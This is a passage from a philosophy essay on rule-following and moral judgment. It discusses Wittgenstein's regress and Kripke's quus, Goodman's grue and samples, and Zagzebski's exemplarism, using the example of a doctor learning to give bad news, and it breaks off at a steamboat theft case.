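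Wittgenstein also imagines a worker who has a table with written signs in one column and pictures of building stones in the other. In training, the worker learned to run his finger straight across from left to right. Someone could read the table in a different pattern, so one might add a diagram of arrows to show how to read it. But then someone could ask for a further rule to explain the arrows. Wittgenstein asks whether the table was incomplete without the arrows. The worker was finding the right stones without them, so it is hard to see what the table lacked.

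Wittgenstein's best-known case is a pupil learning to continue number series. The teacher has tested him up to 1000. When she asks him to keep adding 2 past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She protests, and he answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the earlier examples doesn't help, because he agrees with all of them. He naturally takes the order to mean that the step grows by 2 after every thousand, so that he should count in twos as far as 1000, in fours from there to 2000, and in sixes for the next thousand. Wittgenstein compares the pupil to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip to the wrist.

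The teacher can truthfully say that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. But did she also mean him to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034, when she never thought of those steps? She could reply that she meant him always to skip one number and write the next, and that every step follows from this. But she and the pupil disagree about what follows from such an instruction.

Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox in section 201 of the book. It seems that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action fits the rule under some interpretation. Any course of action also conflicts with the rule under some interpretation, so it no longer makes sense to speak of accord or conflict. For example, a doctor who falsely told her patient that his scan was clear could claim to have obeyed "do not deceive patients" by interpreting "patients" as people who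 came to the clinic before today.

### Plus and quus

Wittgenstein thought the paradox depended on a misunderstanding. The American philosopher Saul Kripke treated it as the central problem of Wittgenstein's book and gave it a sharper form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains this version in detail.

Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that, if she wants to use "+" as she has always used it, she should answer 5. Perhaps, he suggests, she never meant addition by "+" at all. She meant a function called "quus", written ⊕:

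x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, in every other case

Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. They first differ at the sum she has just done, so all her earlier answers fit quus as well as plus. The number 57 is only an example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out, people are finite and there are infinitely many numbers, so there will always be numbers a person has never dealt with.

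The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and that his suggestion is wild, but he asks what fact about the woman makes it false. That fact would have to make it true that she meant plus, and also show why she *ought* to answer 125 now.

She might appeal to what she intended. But she never told herself that 68 + 57 was to be 125. In a passage Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke observes that she gave herself only finitely many examples of the function. She might say she learned to add by putting two piles together and counting them. The sceptic can answer that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting only for small piles.

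A more promising answer is that she was always disposed to say 125 if asked. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, explains why Kripke rejects this. If she means plus, there are infinitely many truths about how she ought to use the sign, but her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime. She is also disposed to make mistakes, and someone who tends to forget to carry the one can still mean addition.

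If no fact determines what the woman means, the sceptic concludes that there is "no such thing as meaning anything by any word". Kripke finds in Wittgenstein a "sceptical solution", in which we stop looking for such a fact but still say what people mean. On this view, others may say that the woman means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kripke endorses neither the argument nor the solution. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

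Kripke's sceptic raises a more fundamental problem than Kant does. Kant assumes that a rule has a definite content and asks how anyone judges that a case falls under it, whereas the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which rule a person was following.

O'Neill needs Kant's regress argument, but Kripke's radical scepticism about meaning would undermine her position. She holds that principles constrain people even though they leave several acts open. If nothing settles what "deceive" means, the principle against deceiving patients does not forbid falsely telling a patient "The scan was clear", and it constrains nobody.

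### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Many readers of Wittgenstein think he offered exactly that. Johannessen reports that most Wittgenstein scholars attacked Kripke, "with an odd fervour", for forgetting the second part of section 201. There Wittgenstein says the paradox arises because people give one interpretation after another, each of which satisfies them until they think of the next. He infers that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", which people show in what they call obeying the rule, or going against it, in actual cases. He proposes to use the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

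This makes it awkward to call the missing ability "interpretive judgment", or to say, as O'Neill does, that ostension always "requires interpretation". Suppose the doctor interprets her colleague's example, in Wittgenstein's sense, as "let the patient set the pace". She now has another expression to apply, and if applying an expression always took an interpretation, she would have to interpret this one too. However good she became at interpreting, she would only produce more formulas and never get as far as speaking to the patient. So the ability that O'Neill's argument calls for can't consist of interpreting.

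O'Neill could reply that she was using the word loosely, to mean taking something in one way rather than another. The doctor does that when she hears "Is it bad?" as a plea for reassurance, and she need not put the question into other words first. This reply saves the argument, but O'Neill would still have to drop the word "always", because someone may be able to take an example in several ways without having any doubt about it at the time. Wittgenstein says in section 213 that a doubt was possible in certain circumstances, but that this doesn't mean he did doubt, or even could have.

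The philosopher John McDowell made the second part of section 201 the centre of his reading in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984). He thinks that the paradox comes from assuming that to understand a rule is always to have an interpretation of it. Anyone who assumes this faces two bad options. Either each interpretation needs another behind it, so that nothing ever settles what the rule requires, or some final interpretation cannot itself be open to interpretation. Wittgenstein's picture of the second option is a set of rails laid invisibly to infinity, and nobody has anything like that in mind when she adds. McDowell rejects the assumption. On his view, people who have grown up with adding simply understand what "68 + 57" asks for. (He also used Wittgenstein's remarks to argue that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows, but that is a further claim.)

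Kripke's sceptic would object that the pupil who wrote 1004 had been trained too, and that training may explain why people respond as they do without showing that any of them respond correctly. Wittgenstein considers a similar objection. After he says that he has learned to react to a signpost in a particular way, an objector complains that this gives only the cause of his reaction. He answers that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. Philosophers still dispute whether a custom can supply a standard of correctness or is only a lot of people doing the same thing.

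Scholars also disagree about how much theory to read into section 201. Johannessen, in *The Paradox in PU § 201*, takes Wittgenstein to be attacking one definite idea, that an interpretation must always come between an expression and its use. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that the section undermines itself and so should not be read as opposing a definite theory of rule-following. If Lane is right, McDowell has misread the book. The point about interpretation would still hold, because Kant's regress leads to it independently of Wittgenstein.

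### Easy cases in law

Legal philosophers including Andrei Marmor, Timothy Endicott and Frederick Schauer have resisted the view that applying the law always means interpreting it. Marmor applies section 201 to the argument between Hart and Fuller about a rule banning vehicles from the park. Fuller thought even an ordinary car is an easy case only because the rule's purpose is so obvious. Marmor replies that anyone who understands the rule already knows that it keeps ordinary cars out, and that interpretation is for cases that raise a doubt, such as roller skates. Schauer's work helps explain why lawyers might think otherwise, since people seldom go to court over easy cases.

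The same holds for the doctor. She understands the words "do not deceive patients," and that is enough for her to know, without interpreting them, that she can't tell this man his scan was clear.

This answer to Fuller only partly succeeds. He could agree that nobody interprets the rule before stopping a car at the gate and still maintain that the gatekeeper grasps a rule with a purpose. The regress shows that people must grasp some rules directly. It doesn't show whether they grasp the wording, the purpose or both, so it doesn't settle whether the rule forbids the soldiers' truck.

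A case that is easy now can also become hard later. Wittgenstein writes that a signpost "sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes not", and whether it does is an empirical matter. If local boys have been turning the signposts round, a walker has good reason to doubt one she followed without trouble last week. On a hospital ward, the rule "no visitors after eight" is clear until a man arrives at nine because his wife is dying.

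### What can stop the regress

Judgment cannot consist in applying another rule, giving another interpretation or obeying an inner voice. Wittgenstein considers the idea that people continue a series by following an intuition, and asks how they would know how to obey it, or know that it wasn't misleading them. If the doctor feels she should slow down, she still has to work out how slowly to speak.

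An ability to respond to cases directly, which people acquire through training and practice, can stop the regress. When Wittgenstein writes "I obey the rule blindly", he means that in the ordinary case he isn't choosing between interpretations. A person with this ability can usually give some reasons for what she did, but only up to a point. The doctor might explain that she waited because the patient was still taking off his coat, and that people take in very little while struggling with a sleeve. If someone kept asking why that was a reason to wait, she would eventually have nothing to add. Wittgenstein describes this as reaching bedrock, where his spade is turned and he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

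Wittgenstein insists that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it, so the ability to apply rules must allow for mistakes. He doesn't treat "This is simply what I do" as proof that a person is right, and it would be a poor defence for a doctor who has misled somebody.

The regress argument also leaves room for deliberation. Before a hard conversation, the doctor may read the guidelines, put them into her own words and argue about them with a colleague for an hour. The regress requires only that her deliberation end in something other than another formula. Rules for applying rules remain useful. On Wittgenstein's account, an explanation prevents a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, but need not prevent every misunderstanding someone could imagine. For example, a hospital that knows its new doctors tend to hide behind the word "positive" can make a rule against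 it.

### The comparison with addition

Kant's regress applies to all rules, not just moral ones, and Wittgenstein and Kripke took their main examples from arithmetic, where rules seem to need judgment least.

A child who adds 68 and 57 on paper starts with 8 and 7, which make 15. She writes down 5 and carries 1. Then 6, 5 and the carried 1 make 12, so the answer is 125. This method and the sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, are all the rules she needs to add numbers of any length. But to apply them, she has to recognise a 7 when she sees one and know which column is on the right. If she followed a further rule for that, she would have to apply that rule too, so she faces the same regress as the doctor.

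Yet addition is *computable*, meaning that an algorithm gives the correct answer for every pair of whole numbers. A pocket calculator can add without a rule for applying its rules, because its circuits simply change from one state to the next. Wittgenstein points out that people talk as if a machine's movements were all present in it from the start, and forget that its parts might bend, break off or melt. So a person may still have to decide whether a calculator that shows 5 for 68 + 57 is a faulty adding machine or a working quus machine, but this doesn't show that adding takes wisdom.

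The regress therefore proves only that not every application of a rule can rest on a further explicit rule. It doesn't rule out an algorithm for answering moral questions, since the same reasoning would rule out an algorithm for addition. If O'Neill reads Kant correctly, he held that judging has no algorithm. He may have been right, but his regress doesn't establish it. If moral judgment can't be formalized, the reason must be something that distinguishes morality from arithmetic.

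A moral principle may leave the choice of action open because it is broad. Wittgenstein contrasts the formula *y* = *x*² with *y* ≠ *x*². When *x* is 3, the first makes *y* 9, while the second rules out 9 and allows any other number. "Do not deceive patients" resembles the second formula, since it excludes some acts and leaves the rest open. But the regress of rules for applying rules affects both formulas equally, so it can't explain the difference between them. The regress also doesn't prevent someone from replacing an open moral formula with one that selects a single act, although the replacement might select the wrong act.

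### Whether disagreement makes the difference

A defender of O'Neill can point out instead that people trained in arithmetic get the same answers. Wittgenstein notes that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. He is willing to say that, for people with the right training, the order "add 3" completely determines every step. He also thinks that people must agree in their judgments, as well as in their definitions, to communicate at all. Even what we call measuring depends partly on getting fairly constant results. In ethics, people with excellent training often give different answers, so ethics may lack the agreement that lets people do arithmetic without much judgment.

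The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Thomas Percival, the physician who thought that a patient could lose his right to a dangerous truth, would have disagreed with a modern doctor about whether to reassure a dying man falsely, but they would have agreed that the reassurance was false and would deceive him. They differ over which duty takes priority. They could hardly argue about when doctors may deceive people if they did not already agree, over a wide range of cases, about what deceiving is.

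Whether people agree on an answer is also a separate question from whether an algorithm could produce it. Friends recognise one another's faces instantly and agree about whose face it is, though none of them could write down a method for doing so. A committee could adopt an exact points system for allocating hospital beds that half the staff thought unjust. Moral disagreement therefore doesn't show that no algorithm could give the right answers. Universal agreement wouldn't show that an algorithm was producing the answers, or even that they were right, since every physician in 1803 might have sided with Percival and been wrong.

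Checking may not settle a moral disagreement. When two clerks get different totals for the same column of figures, they add it up again and one of them finds her mistake. But two doctors who disagree about whether to give a frightened patient his survival figures may review the whole case, find no mistake, and still disagree. Anyone who designed a formal procedure for such decisions would have no undisputed answers to test it against, and would have to decide whose judgments it should match.

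## Why an example does not say which of its features matter

Doctors learn to give bad news partly by watching other doctors do it. Kant's regress is a good reason to teach them this way, since nobody can teach a skill by stating rules alone. But suppose a doctor watches a colleague do it well. The colleague sees the patient on the day the result arrives, closes the door, asks what she suspects, and then tells her bluntly. The doctor still has to work out which of these things to copy, because watching the conversation doesn't show which of them made it go well.

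O'Neill says in one sentence that people can take an example in more than one way, and calls the point well known. The philosophers who made it well known were mostly writing about how people learn words. Some of their doubts matter more for the doctor than others.

### Two nuts and a rabbit

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a speaker who points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." He calls this definition perfectly exact, but a learner who doesn't know what the speaker wants to name could take "two" as the name of this group of nuts. If the speaker did want to name the group, the learner could mistake the name for a number. Similarly, when someone points to a man and gives his name, the learner might take the word for a colour, a race or a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concludes that "an ostensive definition can be variously interpreted in every case".

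The speaker might prevent the mistake by saying "This number is called 'two'", provided the learner knows what a number is. Pointing more carefully doesn't help. Wittgenstein asks the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour, and to say how they did it. Most people would say they concentrated on something different each time, and someone pointing to the shape might run a finger along the edge. But a hearer could watch the finger, and even feel everything the speaker feels, and still go on to use the word for something else.

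Pointing to an example teaches a word when the learner already knows what kind of thing is being named. "That is called 'sepia'" helps someone who knows that the speaker is explaining a colour. "This is the king" helps someone who knows what a piece in a game is, which he may have picked up by watching people play, without ever learning a rule. Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, takes this to show that naming presupposes too much ability with language to be the foundation of that ability.

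The doctor knows that her colleague is showing her how to give bad news, so she ignores his tie, just as the learner who has watched some chess ignores the wood the king is made of. But she still does not know which of the bluntness, the timing, the closed door and the opening question matter, because each could be part of giving bad news well.

In *Word and Object*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) raises a more radical doubt. He imagines a linguist working on a language that no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a stage of a rabbit (a brief slice of its life) and an undetached part of one, so anyone who points to the rabbit also points to these. To tell which of them "gavagai" means, the linguist would need to ask something like "Is this the same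 gavagai as that?", but he can't ask this until he has worked out how the language expresses sameness. According to a passage quoted in *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, a linguist who settles on "rabbit" assumes that the speaker is enough like him to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages.

More experience would rule out some translations. If the linguist thinks "gavagai" might mean "I sure am hungry", he can drop that idea when he hears the word from someone who has just eaten. But seeing more rabbits won't help him decide between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" (a brief period of a rabbit's existence), because he always sees both together.

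The doctor's problem is milder than the linguist's, because she and her colleague share a language. Her problem is that some features have gone together in every conversation she has seen. Her colleague always sits down and always has half an hour to spare, so his patients may be grateful for the time rather than the chair. Unlike a rabbit and its stages, sitting down and having time can occur separately. If she is there on a day when he sits down with only four minutes before his next appointment, she will learn something about which one matters that twenty of his usual conversations could not have taught her.

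### A sample of cloth

In *Ways of Worldmaking*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman explores what makes something a sample through the story of Mrs Tricias. She chooses a fabric from an upholsterer's sample book and orders enough for a chair and a sofa, insisting that it be exactly like the sample. The shop sends her several hundred two-by-three-inch pieces of cloth with zigzag edges. Months later she chooses a chocolate cupcake at a bakery and orders enough for fifty guests. The baker, whose husband runs the textile shop, has heard about her and delivers one enormous cake.

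A swatch is a sample of the cloth's colour, weave and texture but not of its size or shape. A sample cupcake is a sample of size and shape too, but not of the day it was baked, because a customer who orders fifty cakes wants them fresh. Goodman points out that if a swatch were a sample of all its properties, it would be a sample only of itself. There is also no fixed set of properties that samples always show. If someone asks what an upholsterer's sample is and the shopkeeper holds up the same swatch, its size and zigzag edges count too.

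The colleague's conversation with the retired teacher can also be an example of different things. A nurse who teaches hand hygiene might point to the colleague's rolled-up sleeves. An architect planning new consulting rooms might notice that the door shut properly and that both chairs were the same height. Neither has misunderstood the example. "Do it the way he did" is incomplete until people know what he is supposed to be an example of, and even "an example of giving bad news" doesn't tell them which features to copy. The Mrs Tricias story is funny because upholsterers and their customers agree so well on what a swatch shows. Doctors agree that sleeves don't matter to the conversation, but they could easily disagree about whether the bluntness does.

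Goodman's account partly supports O'Neill. She writes that "illustrations must be illustrations of something", and places Kant in a long tradition, from the parables and Aesop to modern moral education, in which any point that one example makes could have been made by another. But she also thinks that an example must illustrate a principle, and the swatch counts against this. Shops keep swatches because customers can't describe a shade of green exactly enough in words. Similarly, the doctor may remember how long her colleague stayed silent and aim for a silence *like that*, without being able to state a principle about silences that is nearly as exact.

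So a person can take more from an example than she can put into words. But O'Neill's conclusion still holds, because many different silences would be like that one, just as many bolts of cloth match one swatch. The doctor would also still have to know that the silence was worth copying.

### Counting the possible lessons

The doctor can learn more than one conversation would teach her, because she can watch several. Suppose she noticed ten things about the first. Her colleague closed the door, sat down, asked the teacher what she suspected, told her bluntly that the cancer was back, and then kept quiet. He did this on the day the result arrived, a Tuesday, with his sleeves rolled up and the teacher's daughter in the room, and he had known the teacher for eleven years.

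Suppose also that some combination of these ten features, from a single feature to all ten, made the conversation go well. Each feature is either in the combination or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possibilities, excluding the combination with no features.

Next, the doctor watches another doctor give bad news to a bus driver. It is a Thursday, they have never met, the driver has come alone, and this doctor's sleeves are buttoned. The other six features are the same, and the conversation goes well. If one combination of features explains both successes, it must lie within those six, so 2⁶ − 1 = 63 candidates remain. A third doctor stands beside a farmer's bed on an open ward, three days after his result came in. She asks what he suspects, tells him bluntly and keeps quiet, and this goes well too. All three conversations share only three of the six features, which leaves 2³ − 1 =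 7 candidates.

The doctor then sees a fourth doctor's conversation go badly. The fourth doctor is blunt and then quiet, but he doesn't ask first, and his patient, who thought she had come to collect a prescription, takes in nothing. The lesson can't be bluntness alone, silence alone, or the two together, because this conversation had both. The remaining candidates are asking first, asking first and being blunt, asking first and keeping quiet, and all three. Each candidate includes asking first, so after four conversations the doctor has learned that asking first is part of the lesson.

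The bad conversation helped because it was nearly a good one. If the fourth doctor had asked nothing, hinted vaguely at the result and then chattered about the parking, he would have done none of the three things, and his example would have ruled out none of the seven candidates. *Moral Paradigms* (Wolgast, 1995) mentions an unpublished remark by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg that wickedness gradually loses its power to exemplify moral badness as it becomes more extreme. Wolgast endorses the remark for different reasons, but the count of candidates suggests another, which is that a monster differs from a decent person in so many ways that nobody can tell from his example which small change would make a decent person worse.

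Quine, too, thought that repeated pointing could teach. In an essay in *From a Logical Point of View*, he imagines someone pointing to the river Caÿster. A single act of pointing could pick out the river or only the water in it at that moment. By pointing at different times and places and saying each time, "This is the Caÿster," the speaker eliminates more and more alternatives. But Quine adds that the listener is helped by "his own tendency to favor the most natural groupings". The doctor had similar help, since she started with a list of ten features.

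### Where the list comes from

The sums depended on two assumptions that the doctor could not have learned from the conversations. One was that the lesson is a simple combination of features, the same each time. But the teacher may have done well because her doctor asked first, and the bus driver because his doctor kept quiet. Or the lesson might be to ask first unless the patient is a doctor herself.

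Suppose the lesson could be any rule that sorts conversations into good and bad by the ten features. There are 1,024 possible profiles, from a conversation with none of the features to one with all ten. A rule classes each profile as good or bad, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Each time the doctor watches a conversation with a new profile, she rules out half of the remaining rules. But however many she watches, exactly half of the rules that remain class any given unseen profile as good and half class it as bad, so she learns nothing about a new kind of patient. She made progress earlier only because she had assumed that the lesson was simple.

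The other assumption was the list itself, and Goodman showed why this matters with an invented word, "grue". In the version in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, an object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. They naturally conclude that all emeralds are green, but the thousand emeralds were also all grue. If seeing instances of a generalisation were enough to support it, they would equally support the generalisation that all emeralds are grue, which implies that the next one will be blue.

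A trick like Kripke's quus also works on conduct. Call a conversation "frasive" if it is frank and took place before this afternoon, or evasive and takes place from this afternoon onwards. All the good conversations the doctor has watched were frank, and therefore frasive. If she copies their frankness this afternoon, she will tell her patient that the cancer is back, but if she copies their frasiveness, she will avoid the subject. More examples won't help, since any conversation she has already watched is frank if and only if it is frasive.

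A more ordinary word than "frasive" could cause the same trouble. The retired teacher was blunt, so when the colleague was blunt with her, he was both speaking plainly and matching her style. The doctor's patient this afternoon makes jokes when he is frightened, so speaking plainly to him and matching his style are different things. The doctor's memory of the teacher supports both equally.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have relied on it far more often when reasoning from past cases to new ones. This plausibly explains which features people pick out, but it is less reassuring in ethics, where people have relied on some very bad categories for centuries. Physicians in Thomas Percival's day had a well-entrenched idea of the patient who could not bear the truth. A young doctor in 1803 who watched several such patients die calmly after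 a kind lie would have concluded, as his profession had prepared him to, that doctors should lie to patients of that kind.

The grue example therefore shows that people bring something to examples that they did not get from those examples. This could be a principle, as Kant and O'Neill would prefer, but it could also be a habit, a shared human reaction, or a vocabulary learned in childhood. The example also doesn't rule out comparing whole cases without a list of features, though anyone who does that still needs a sense of which similarities matter.

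### Whether the model is a good one

The doctor's sums also depended on somebody deciding that three of the conversations went well and one went badly. If the farmer's doctor was pleased only because the farmer didn't cry, the doctor doing the sums may have been learning from a failure.

Kant made this the centre of his objection to moral models. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that nobody could do morality a worse service than to try to derive it from examples. Before anyone can use an example as a model, she has to judge by moral principles whether it deserves to be one. People must compare even the Holy One of the Gospels with their idea of moral perfection before they can recognise him as perfect, and Kant notes that Jesus himself asked why anyone called him good. He concludes that imitation has no place in morality. Examples can only encourage people,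 by showing that what the moral law commands is possible and by making it visible.

In a later book on religion, Kant himself presented Christ as the archetype of moral perfection, which O'Neill describes as a traditional ostensive example. This involves no contradiction, because a person can model herself on someone whose goodness she has already recognised.

Kant is surely right that "he did it" never shows that an act was good. A cult's members can describe their leader's conduct in detail and still be wrong to copy it. But Kant's assumption that people can recognise goodness only by comparing it with an idea they already have seems doubtful. A child in hospital can tell that one nurse is kind and another isn't, long before she has any idea of moral perfection to compare them with. Similarly, people recognised gold for thousands of years without knowing what made it gold.

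### "Persons like that"

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski built a moral theory on this comparison with gold, and in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010) she calls it exemplarism. She starts from an account of words such as "gold" and "water" that the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On that account, gold is roughly whatever is the same element as *that*, where the speaker points to a sample, rather than whatever fits a certain description. People could therefore refer to gold before anyone knew about atoms, and even when they believed false things about it, and chemists later discovered what they had been referring to.

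Zagzebski proposes that good persons are "persons like that", where the speaker points to someone such as Confucius, Jesus or Francis of Assisi. The speaker can refer to good people this way without knowing what makes them good. Admiration guides the speaker's choice of whom to point to, so no prior description or principle is needed. Careful observation can then reveal what makes these exemplars good, and Zagzebski counts stories about them as observation.

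Zagzebski defines the other main moral terms in the same way. A virtue is a trait we admire in an admirable person. A right act is the one that such a person would take the balance of reasons to favour in the circumstances, and a duty is an act they would feel guilty for not doing. A good life is one that admirable people desire. *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, the 2017 book in which she developed the theory, draws its examples from heroes, saints and sages.

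This theory is the most serious challenge to Kant's claim that principles come first. It explains how people who disagree about the nature of goodness can still be talking about the same thing, and why biographies can change someone's moral views when arguments do not. Admiration also makes people want to be like the person they admire. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, gives this as a reason to think the theory can serve moral education as well as philosophy.

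### Like that in what respect?

A sample belongs to many kinds. A gold ring is also a piece of metal, a solid, a yellow thing and a piece of jewellery. If someone points to it and says that gold is whatever is like that, she hasn't said whether a brass ring counts. Philosophers of language call this the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to point to the ring *as* a sample of one kind rather than another. Wittgenstein raised the same difficulty about defining "two" by pointing to two nuts.

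Zagzebski's examples avoid the problem by adding a noun. Gold is the same *element* as that, water is the same *liquid*, and a human is a member of the same *species*. "Persons like that" has a noun too, but it narrows the comparison much less, since everyone is a person. Francis of Assisi was also Italian, a rich merchant's son and a man who gave away his possessions. Adding "morally" to "like that" would help only someone who could already tell which of his traits were moral ones.

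Zagzebski can answer that the question is meant to be open. A speaker who points to Francis leaves later investigators to find out which of his properties are essential to his goodness, just as people who pointed to water left chemists to discover that it is H₂O. This is a fair reply about what "good" refers to, but it depends on investigators knowing what sort of property to look for. Zagzebski admits that although observation may reveal an exemplar's deep and important properties, deciding what *counts* as deep and important "is not itself empirical".

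Moral exemplars may also have no single underlying nature to find. Every piece of gold has the same atomic structure, but Zagzebski cites research by the psychologists Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig which suggests that there are three distinct types of moral exemplar: the just, the brave and the caring. Exemplarism, as stated in Prospect's *Are moral philosophers forming their theories back to front*, likewise allows that exemplars differ from one another and have a far more complex structure than water. "Good person" might turn out to be like "jade", a word that people thought named one kind of stone until mineralogists found that it covered two. Walker and Hennig's research concerns what exemplars are like and leaves open which of their traits admirers go on to copy.

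Zagzebski's theory contains a better answer to the qua problem, because admiration can pick out its object more exactly than pointing can. She writes that a person who is admirable in some respect is imitable in that respect. When the doctor watched her colleague, she may have felt admiration as he stopped talking and let the silence go on, and felt nothing about his sleeves. If so, her feeling picked out a feature before she could describe it. People probably do learn this way, and it makes the example much less ambiguous. But admiration can also spread from one feature to others. A student who admires a brilliant surgeon can come to admire his rudeness, and may take years to notice that the surgery was good in spite of it.

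Even if "persons like that" does refer to good people, the doctor may not know what to do. Putnam said that he could refer to elms, though he was bad at recognising them, because other speakers could recognise them. Zagzebski accepts that people who depend on experts in this way lack the experts' understanding, and she wants as many people as possible to be able to identify exemplars. She also compares a moral theory to a map of the world, which nobody uses to find a street. Her theory yields a manual for action only with the help of stories and other moral practices. That manual will be vague, but she prefers a vague manual to a wrong one.

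Under Zagzebski's definition of a right act, the doctor can ask what her exemplar would think he had most reason to do with this patient. If he is a retired teacher, her memory of him doesn't contain the answer. If he is a colleague in the next office, she can ask him, but then she is relying on his judgment, and he has never met the patient. The right answer for him may also be wrong for her, since Zagzebski concedes that an exemplar can have reasons that an ordinary person lacks, and vice versa. A man known for his gentleness, for example, might be able to speak bluntly where a stranger would sound brutal.

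So exemplarism conflicts with O'Neill's view less than it first appears to. Exemplarists think people can identify a good model without principles, but they don't claim that people can then act well without judgment.

### Admiring the wrong person

People admire bullies, frauds and charming liars. Birondo (2017), in a review of Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, notes that exemplars are the people we admire "upon reflection". Zagzebski trusts admiration only when it survives both reflection and other people's criticism. She says this doesn't guarantee that admiration is reliable, but people have no such guarantee for their eyesight or memory either. They can only use their faculties as conscientiously as possible.

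The case of Jean Vanier tests this reply. Vanier founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without learning disabilities live together, and many regarded him as a living saint. Zagzebski's 2010 essay mentions research on participants in L'Arche among its studies of exemplars. In 2020, the year after Vanier died, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche reported that he had sexually exploited several women, some of whom had come to him for spiritual guidance. His admirers had reflected on him for decades, and their admiration had withstood criticism because most critics didn't know about the women either.

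Exemplarism can survive one such mistake. People can drop a false exemplar from the list, just as they can stop calling another clear liquid water once they learn that it isn't. But the comparison fails if most of the list is wrong. Zagzebski explains that speakers can't be mistaken about most of what they call water, because there is nothing to get right when they first point to a substance. People can be wrong about who is good, however, and she accepts that a community could be so wrong about its exemplars that even its concept of the good was mistaken. Percival's colleagues, for example, might have pointed to a doctor who lied tenderly to the dying and said that good doctors were doctors like that. *Moral Exemplarity* (2024), an article that has Vanier among its subjects, argues that her theory of reference runs into trouble here, when a social or moral revolution changes whom people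 see as exemplars.

Some independent check on admiration would help. Stueber's *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective* raises worries about exemplarism and then turns to Adam Smith, who thought people could correct their moral feelings by imagining how an impartial spectator would react. A student who tried this might realise that she admires the surgeon mainly because he once praised her. But to imagine the spectator's reaction, she must have some idea of which of the surgeon's features the spectator would react to.

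Zagzebski's best reply is that emotion also corrected the mistake in Vanier's case. When people learned what he had done, they stopped admiring him, and most didn't have to consult a principle first. This is a good answer to Kant, who thought they would need one. But they had to be disposed to react that way to those facts, and pointing to Vanier could never have given them that disposition.

The same thing could happen to the doctor on a smaller scale. Suppose she runs into the retired teacher's daughter, who says that her mother went home that day with no idea whether the cancer was treatable, and had been too in awe of the consultant to ask. The doctor would think less of the conversation she had been trying to copy, because she already cared whether patients understand what their doctors tell them.

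## How a new case is judged to be like an old one

The conversation with the retired teacher has turned out to be a poor model, so the doctor thinks about the bus driver instead. The driver's doctor asked what he suspected before telling him that his cancer was back, and he went home understanding his situation. Even if she knows that asking first made the difference, she still has to decide whether her patient is enough like the driver for the same approach to work. Both men came to the hospital alone. But the driver had guessed his result weeks earlier, and her patient seems to think that his doctors have caught the cancer early again.

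One of O'Neill's premises is that an example and a new case never match in every feature. The doctor therefore can't simply repeat what worked before, but has to know which differences matter.

### "Treat like cases alike"

People often say that fairness means treating like cases alike, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. The maxim never applies if cases must be alike in every respect, and it leads to contradictory conclusions if they need only be alike in some respect. For example, the doctor's patient came alone, as the driver did, so she should ask what he suspects and then tell him. But he is also frightened, as was a woman on the ward who begged to hear nothing until her sister arrived, so by the same reasoning the doctor should say nothing.

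Counting similarities doesn't show which old case a new one is most like if every way of grouping cases counts as a property that the cases in the group share. With three cases, A, B and C, A and B are together in two groups, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. A and C are also together in two, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, so by this count A is as similar to B as it is to C. With *N* cases, any two of them share 2^(*N*−2) groups, because each of the other *N* − 2 cases can be in or out. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s and called it the ugly duckling theorem, because it makes an ugly duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

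Most of these groups are silly, and anyone comparing real cases would ignore them, but doing so requires a view about which properties matter. A *relevant likeness* is a similarity between two cases that gives a reason to treat them alike. Until people know which likenesses are relevant, they can't use the maxim to decide what to do.

The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier, in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, gives the example of two men convicted of theft, one of whom gets three years and the other three months. Unless there is a relevant difference between them, the law has treated them inconsistently. A judge who gives such different sentences should be able to say what the difference is.

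### Money stolen on a steamboat

On the night of 17 June 1889, Harry Adams took the steamer *Drew* from New York to Albany, on his way to St Paul, Minnesota. He was carrying $160 for the journey. Before going to sleep he locked his cabin door, fastened the windows and left the money in his clothes. Somebody stole it while he slept, apparently by reaching in through the window. A jury found that Adams had not been careless and that $160 was a reasonable sum to carry. Nobody had proved that the steamboat company was careless either, so the court had to decide whether the company must repay him anyway.

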